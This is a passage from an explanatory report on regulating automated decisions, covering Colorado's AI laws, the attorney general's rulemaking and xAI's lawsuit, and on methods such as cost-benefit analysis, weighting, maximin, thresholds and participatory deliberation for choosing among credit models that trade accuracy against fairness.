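| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, limits, and steps taken against discrimination | Uses, limits, types of training data, and instructions for use and human review |
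| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, and human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The human reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence, not simply default to the system's output. Applicants can have false data corrected, but not a score or prediction. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules count as compliant with the law in their insurance business.

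Applicants can still sue developers and deployers under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defence. The court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither party can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

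The new law's main weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination in advance. A refused tenant will learn that a model influenced the decision, but not whether the model refuses her group more often than others. The impact assessments in the 2024 law might have revealed such a pattern.

### Rulemaking and enforcement

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. The first draft, dated August 11 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), also proposed standards for deciding when a system materially influences a decision (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on October 6, and the office scheduled a public hearing for October 26.

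For the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked that the duties begin no earlier than 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

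Companies already have some of the delay they want. On April 27, at the request of both sides, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the attorney general from enforcing SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and from investigating violations. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the final rules, and the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the rules became final on December 18, for example, xAI would have until January 15 to file. If the court then ruled on March 1, the attorney general could act only on violations after March 15.

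The docket listed no such request by mid-November. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, because the new law omits the duty of care, the disclosures about discrimination and the diversity exemption. The company could still object to having to describe Grok's limits and training data, but that would be a weaker speech claim because those descriptions are mostly facts about a product.

The pause does not change when the new duties begin, and it does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under discrimination law.

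### Writing requirements for a law that may change

A landlord that began planning a tenant-screening system in 2024 has since had to prepare for two laws and three starting dates: February 1, 2026, June 30, 2026 and January 1, 2027. Both laws require notice before the decision, an explanation after a refusal, correction of wrong data and review by someone who can reverse the outcome, so these are the safest requirements to design for. The landlord can settle them early and leave the wording of notices until the final rules appear.

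The system should also keep the model's estimate separate from the rule that turns it into a decision, and log both with the model's version number. The landlord could then change the cut-off or send more cases to a reviewer without retraining the model. SB 26-189 requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. The law covers decisions made from its starting date onward, so a model built in 2025 gets no exemption like the one the EU gives older systems.

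A landlord that also operates in California needs to check that state's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only when a system makes a decision without human involvement, and that in those cases they generally require an opt-out or a human appeal. The landlord could record, for each state, whether a person actually reviews the system's output before the decision.

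Someone should be responsible for rechecking the requirements when the rules become final, when the court rules on xAI's request and shortly before launch. As with Regulation B, the record should not give one law as the sole reason for a bias test. An entry could read: "Calculate the selection-rate ratio by race and sex every quarter, and investigate any result below 0.8. Reasons: company policy, Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, Fair Housing Act. Recheck if any of these changes, and delete only if none still applies."

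## Methods for settling conflicts between fairness rules

A team with good records can keep a requirement in place when a law changes, but it still has to choose when two of its requirements conflict. Suppose the hypothetical lender has built four credit models. None uses a protected characteristic, and each applies a single cut-off to everyone. The lender makes only personal loans, in a state that does not recognise disparate impact, so it can legally use any of the four.

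| | Predictive strength | Loss of strength | Extra defaulters approved | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.49 | 2% | 6 | 0.79 |
| Model 3 | 0.48 | 4% | 12 | 0.83 |
| Model 4 | 0.40 | 20% | 60 | 0.91 |

Predictive strength is the KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates repayers from defaulters. The extra defaulters are out of 600 applicants who would default, as in the earlier example. The validators want Model 1, and the policy team wants Model 4.

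### Why no formula works every time

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking and always satisfy five modest conditions. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the theorem also applies to engineering design, where the rankings come from criteria instead of voters. Van de Poel built on that argument in 2015 when he compared methods for settling value conflicts.

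| Arrow's condition | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|
| Collective rationality | The procedure ranks every pair of models. If it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z |
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works whatever order each criterion puts the models in |
| Pareto principle | If every criterion favours X over Y, so does the procedure |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y does not depend on whether Z is available |
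| No dictator | No single criterion always settles the order |

Simple procedures soon break one of these conditions. Suppose the lender compares models X, Y and Z on predictive strength, approval gap and ease of explanation, and prefers whichever model in each pair does better on two of the three. If the models rank X-Y-Z on the first criterion, Y-Z-X on the second and Z-X-Y on the third, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so none of them is best.

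Adding up points can break the independence condition. A common spreadsheet method gives the best model on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, scores the others proportionally in between, and averages the results. Among the lender's four models, Model 3 wins with 69 points, ahead of Model 2 with 63. If the lender removes Model 4, which came joint last, Model 2 wins with 57 and Model 3 falls to 50.

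A lender that ranks legality first avoids these problems, but legality then overrides the other norms whenever they conflict with it, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. The ranking also does not help the lender choose here, because all four models are lawful.

Although the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, it does not prevent the lender from making a well-reasoned choice among these particular models.

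### Measurements that avoid the theorem

Arrow's theorem assumes that the designer knows only each criterion's ranking of the options. Van de Poel describes three kinds of extra information that would make a general procedure possible.

With a common unit, the lender would know how far the selection-rate ratio must rise to make up for losing a hundredth of predictive strength. With a common level, it could judge whether Model 1's approval gap is a worse flaw than Model 4's weak predictions, but not how much worse. It could also choose between the models without a shared scale if each value had its own scale with a true zero, so that one model could be twice as fair as another. Franssen doubts that anyone can measure values in this way. A selection-rate ratio of 0.8 is twice a ratio of 0.4, but it is not necessarily twice as fair.

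Three of van de Poel's six methods (cost-benefit analysis, direct trade-offs and maximin) rely on some common measure. The other three (thresholds, respecification and innovation) do not need one, but they may leave the lender with several acceptable models or none.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis converts every consideration into money. If each default costs the lender $5,000, Models 2, 3 and 4 cost $30,000, $60,000 and $300,000 more than Model 1. The lender must also put a price on narrowing the approval gap. If it values each 0.01 increase in the ratio at $5,000, Model 2 is best, with a net benefit of $5,000 over Model 1. If it values each increase at $10,000, Model 3 is best, with a net benefit of $50,000 over Model 1.

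Economists often estimate such prices by asking people what they would pay for a benefit. People usually name a higher sum when asked what they would accept to give it up. If one question produced the $5,000 and the other the $10,000, the lender's choice of model would depend on how the survey was worded. Measuring benefits in money also gives less weight to poorer applicants, who can afford to pay less for the same benefit.

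Even with an agreed price, the lender would have to decide whether to compare models by net benefit or by net benefit per dollar of cost. At $10,000, Model 3 is best on the first measure and Model 2 on the second. The lender would also have to decide how to discount future gains, since defaults occur within a few years while access to credit may help a family for decades.

Cost-benefit analysis is still useful for the part of the problem that really is about money, such as the cost of the extra defaults.

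### Direct trade-offs and weights

Direct trade-offs compare the values without converting them into money. In the simplest version, the lender chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates:

score = w × predictive strength + (1 − w) × selection-rate ratio

| Weight on strength | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.632 | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.706 | Model 4 |
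| 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.620 | 0.604 | Model 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.533 | 0.535 | 0.533 | 0.477 | Model 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.451 | Model 1 |

Each model scores highest under some weight, so a team that already prefers one model can find a weight to justify it. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because the tie they produce between Models 3 and 4 depends on the scales the lender uses to measure strength and the approval gap.

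A fixed weight also gives a gain of 0.01 in the ratio the same value everywhere on the scale. The lender might reasonably give up more accuracy to raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.79 than from 0.84 to 0.91. It could vary the weight with the ratio, but it would then have to justify more numbers.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, weight fairness measures during model training. Their method minimises prediction error minus a weighted sum of up to eight fairness ratios, where 1 means parity. In one experiment with the COMPAS data, they balanced two of these ratios. The first, assigned to public safety advocates, compares the treatment of individuals with similar records. The second, assigned to civil rights organisations, compares average predictions between racial groups.

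The two ratios were 0.76 and 0.89 with 90% of the weight on the safety advocates' measure, 0.70 and 0.92 with equal weights, and 0.68 and 0.94 with 90% on the civil rights measure. The model's accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 96.3%, which is surprisingly high for predicting reoffending, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Negotiators can still use the experiment to see what each side gives up when the weights change.

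Rahman and colleagues inferred each group's preferences from the literature, without any negotiation between the groups, and acknowledge that the assignments are hypothetical. When choosing each group's preferred model, they also allowed accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points, a limit the groups might dispute. A weighted sum also cannot express a prohibition, because a large enough gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another.

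### Maximin

Maximin picks the option with the highest minimum score. Suppose a panel at the lender rates strength and approval gap on the same 1-to-10 scale.

| | Strength | Approval gap | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Model 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The panel therefore chooses Model 3. This method suits an organisation that wants to avoid a serious failure on any value. The panel does not have to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth, but it must judge that a ratio of 0.72 is a worse flaw than a KS of 0.48, and that is not much easier.

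Maximin can also lead to bad choices because it depends only on the weakest score. Suppose the engineers find a new model with a strength of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.82. Its approval gap is slightly worse than Model 3's, so a panel using a fine enough scale would have to reject it. Few lenders would do so, because the new model predicts as well as Model 1.

### Thresholds

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, and called this "satisficing". A designer can do the same by setting a minimum for each value. Suppose the lender requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80 and its policy allows a 5% loss of predictive strength. The lowest acceptable strength is then 0.475, and only Model 3 meets both limits. If the policy allows only a 2% loss, the minimum rises to 0.49 and no model passes.

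The 0.80 limit is only an illustration, taken from the four-fifths figure used in hiring. No federal lending rule sets a minimum ratio. The 2% limit is close to what the more thorough American lenders accepted.

Thresholds need no common scale and, unlike weights, can express a prohibition. However, they rule out a model that narrowly fails, such as Model 2, which misses the minimum ratio by 0.01 but loses half as much strength as Model 3. The lender may also be unable to tell whether a model meets the threshold. If it measured Model 2's ratio on 1,000 applicants from each group and approved 80% of the favoured group, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 0.75 to 0.84.

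The method works best when a limit comes from outside the dispute, such as from a law, a technical standard or an earlier policy. If the lender sets its limits after seeing the four models, it can choose limits that favour the model it already prefers. When no model passes, the lender can relax a limit, look for another model or decide not to launch. It should record its choice, because if it relaxes the fairness limit without saying so, it is treating a requirement as a preference.

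### Respecification

Respecification means returning to the purpose of a requirement and considering whether another version would serve it better. Van de Poel's example is the search for new refrigerants after governments banned ozone-damaging ones. Chemicals that broke down sooner in the atmosphere were more flammable, so safety conflicted with protecting the environment. Engineers had assumed that safety required a nonflammable coolant. A German manufacturer, encouraged by Greenpeace, used a flammable coolant but showed that the refrigerator as a whole was unlikely to explode. Other European manufacturers followed.

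The lender could re-examine its 2% limit in the same way. If the limit is meant to control losses, a cap of 15 extra defaulters would do that more directly than a percentage of a statistic. Model 3 approves 12 more defaulters than Model 1, so it would fall within the cap. Replacing the limit with the cap would give up nothing the lender had a reason to protect, provided it can afford the losses the cap allows.

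The same method can weaken a requirement while appearing to keep it. For example, the lender could redefine "similar approval rates" to count only applicants with high incomes, and Model 1 might then pass. Van de Poel warns against a new version that seriously weakens the value. A reasonable check is to ask the people who rely on the requirement whether the new version still protects them, and to ask before telling them which model it would favour.

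### Innovation

A new option can ease a conflict that ranking the existing options would not settle. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a dam, but environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close during storms. This design protected most of the estuary's ecology and kept the land behind the barrier safe.

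For the lender, the equivalent might be rent payment records, which could identify reliable borrowers whom credit files do not. New data may create new conflicts, for example with privacy. An innovation may also solve only part of the problem. When kidney specialists refitted their equation without race, the errors shifted but did not disappear.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that there is a limit to how far better algorithms alone can improve both fairness and performance. This limit is the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which no other rule is better on one goal without being worse on the other. For yes-or-no decisions based on a given set of inputs, the frontier depends on the population, on how decisions affect the lender and the applicants, and on the chosen fairness measure, but not on the type of model or the stage at which engineers correct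 for bias. Once the lender reaches the frontier, it needs better information to improve on both goals.

This result could help in disputes over less discriminatory alternatives, because it gives a limit on what any model could achieve with the same data. But the rules on the frontier set a separate cut-off for each group, which American lenders may not do by race or sex. A lawful model may therefore fall short of the limit even if the lender was careful. For some fairness measures, the best rule selects the people in a group who are less likely to succeed. Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a training method produced group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected characteristic, so removing race or sex from the inputs does not guarantee a single cut-off.

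Van de Poel suggests combining the methods. The designer first uses thresholds to remove options that breach clear moral obligations, then looks for better options, and makes direct trade-offs only among those that remain. This order is sensible because it keeps obligations out of the trade-offs. The lender would remove unlawful models, then try the rent data, and only then debate how to weight the fairness rules.

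### Values that share no scale

Some philosophers object that certain values cannot, even in principle, be put on a single scale. Joseph Raz argued, for example, that a person who would consider selling a friend for the right price has not understood what friendship is. Psychologists have found that people similarly resist "taboo trade-offs", in which they would exchange something they regard as sacred for money.

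Van de Poel thinks such refusals to trade off a value may reflect a moral obligation to secure a minimum level of it, and that trade-offs become acceptable above that minimum. This fits lending fairly well. Few people would let a bank refuse to lend to women in return for higher profits, but many would discuss whether a ratio of 0.83 is worth 12 extra defaults.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose the committee cannot choose between Models 3 and 4. If the two were equal, raising Model 3's strength from 0.480 to 0.481 would make it the better choice. If the committee is still undecided after that improvement, the models were not equal.

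Chang argues that more analysis will not settle such a choice, because the existing reasons do not determine which option to take. The decision-maker can instead create a reason for one option by committing to it. For example, a lender might decide to be a company that accepts some extra losses to lend to people whom other banks refuse, and so choose Model 4. A commitment cannot justify an option that ordinary reasons rule out, such as an unlawful one.

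Kozlovski's proposal in *Science and Engineering Ethics* (2022) brings this idea into design.

It suggests that the people affected by a design choice should make the commitment, which for a credit model would include people besides the lender's staff.

The idea explains why a committee can stop looking for the correct weight. Its main risk is that the committee may declare two models on a par when it has not studied them enough. A lender also has to stick to its commitment. Suppose it replaces Model 3 with Model 4 this year, and next year replaces Model 4 with a model that has a strength of 0.47 and a ratio of 0.82. Each change looks defensible, but the lender ends up with a model worse than Model 3 on both measures.

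### Asking the people affected

Researchers have begun to ask people without AI expertise which fairness measures they prefer. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people for a study of credit scoring. Each spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained eight measures, and each ranked three favourites and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers then formed three teams of six people with different preferences and gave each team an hour to agree. One person missed the team session.

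Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first. This measure compares groups' approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as having similar jobs or savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which here meant that a decision stays the same if only the applicant's age, sex or foreign-worker status changes, though two of them tied it with another measure. Nobody gave first place to equal approval rates across whole groups, which is the idea behind the lender's selection-rate ratio.

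One team relied mainly on majority votes. Another insisted on unanimity, got stuck and then looked for a compromise. The third held a debate that a few members dominated. All three teams eventually combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness. They disagreed about which should come first, and one team added a third measure.

These agreements were easier to reach than a real one would be. The teams only had to agree on measures, so they could settle a dispute by adding another measure to the list. They did not have to choose a model or decide how much accuracy to give up. Counterfactual fairness, as the tool defined it, is also a weak safeguard, because a model that does not use sex passes automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for sex.

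In a second study, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let 30 people choose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each and how large a deviation to allow. The analysis covers 26 of them. The researchers excluded the other four because the study concerned outcomes, and these four judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about what applicants could afford. A lender that wants to know what its customers think is fair should include such people.

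The 26 participants chose about six characteristics each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were chosen most often, 21 times each, but 15 people also wanted to protect applicants from being judged on whether they had a telephone. Twenty people used different measures for different characteristics. None of the 128 combinations they chose used equal approval rates. Ten people changed their priorities during the session, so a single questionnaire might not capture a settled view.

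Luo and colleagues describe the participants' limits as stricter than a legal benchmark of 20%. That benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which applies to selection rates. The participants set limits for other measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Surveying people about fairness rules is cheaper than holding a workshop. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) reports 51 responses to a survey of 12 statements that correspond to six definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported equal error rates and leaving sensitive characteristics out of hiring decisions, but they disagreed about equal selection rates when the groups' base rates differ. The two popular requirements are hard to satisfy together, because testers need the sensitive characteristics to compare error rates.

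### Can preferences bind when the law already speaks?

A panel's preferences cannot override a clear legal requirement or prohibition. A lender could not use separate cut-offs for men and women even if every participant in a workshop favoured them. In a state that recognises disparate impact, the lender also could not stop measuring approval rates just because 26 people in a study preferred other measures.

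Another reason for this, besides the authority of legislatures, is that discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities. If nine in ten of a lender's customers belong to the favoured group, a majority vote may well produce a rule that suits that group. The studies also used small samples of people who had nothing at stake in the result, and such samples cannot represent a lender's applicants.

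Preferences matter more where the law leaves a choice, as it does among the four models. They can also reveal concerns that lawyers would not raise, such as the telephone. A company could promise to follow a panel's decision within the law, but management could later withdraw the promise. Without such a promise, a panel can only advise, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found.

### Who decides, and who can object

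People who disagree about the right outcome may still agree on a fair way to reach one. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (De Fine Licht, 2025) proposes such a procedure for public bodies. Officials first define the values and identify the conflict. They then remove clearly inferior options, including any that are worse under every reasonable reading of a vague term such as "transparency". They also check whether engineers can ease the conflict. Only the remaining disputes go to deliberation, followed by a vote if necessary.

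Everyone affected must be able to take part in the deliberation, with help for people who know little about AI. Officials must publish the decision and their reasons, which must be ones that others could accept, not mere self-interest. People must be able to challenge the decision afterwards, and an oversight body must enforce the rules. An "ethical audit trail" records the values at stake, the conflicts between them and the justification for each choice.

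De Fine Licht applies the procedure to a tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and helps decide what support they get. The agency used a neural network that was 68% accurate but hard to explain. A simpler model was easier to explain but only 66% accurate. The agency had also tested a more elaborate model that people could interpret and that was 74% accurate. This model was better than the neural network on both accuracy and explainability, so there was no conflict between the two to deliberate about.

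De Fine Licht suggests that the agency might still have had reasons to prefer the neural network, such as the government's instruction to adopt AI. That is a poor reason to give a jobseeker who has been refused a place on a programme, and it would probably not meet the procedure's condition on acceptable reasons. The agency carried out none of the proposed deliberation when it introduced the tool, so the case illustrates the procedure without showing whether it works in practice.

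The elimination step would not help the lender much, because none of its four models is worse than another on both criteria, so the lender would have to deliberate. The committee could include validators, fair-lending staff, a lawyer and representatives of borrowers, and any executive who overruled it would have to sign a written reason. The record might read: "We chose Model 3. Models 1 and 2 fall below our minimum ratio of 0.80, and Model 4 would approve about 48 more defaulters than Model 3. The validators disagreed. We will review the choice in six months, or when rent data become available."

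A lender may hesitate to publish such a record because a rejected applicant could use it in court. The lender could instead publish the chosen limits and the main reasons, and give the full record to regulators. That would be less open than de Fine Licht recommends for public bodies, but outsiders could still see what the lender had decided to accept.

The lender also needs two kinds of appeal. In the first, a refused applicant can ask a loan officer to correct an error or reconsider the case. The officer cannot change the model, so the applicant or a consumer group also needs a way to complain to the committee that Model 3 was the wrong choice. The committee should have to answer in writing and reopen the decision if the complaint contains new evidence.
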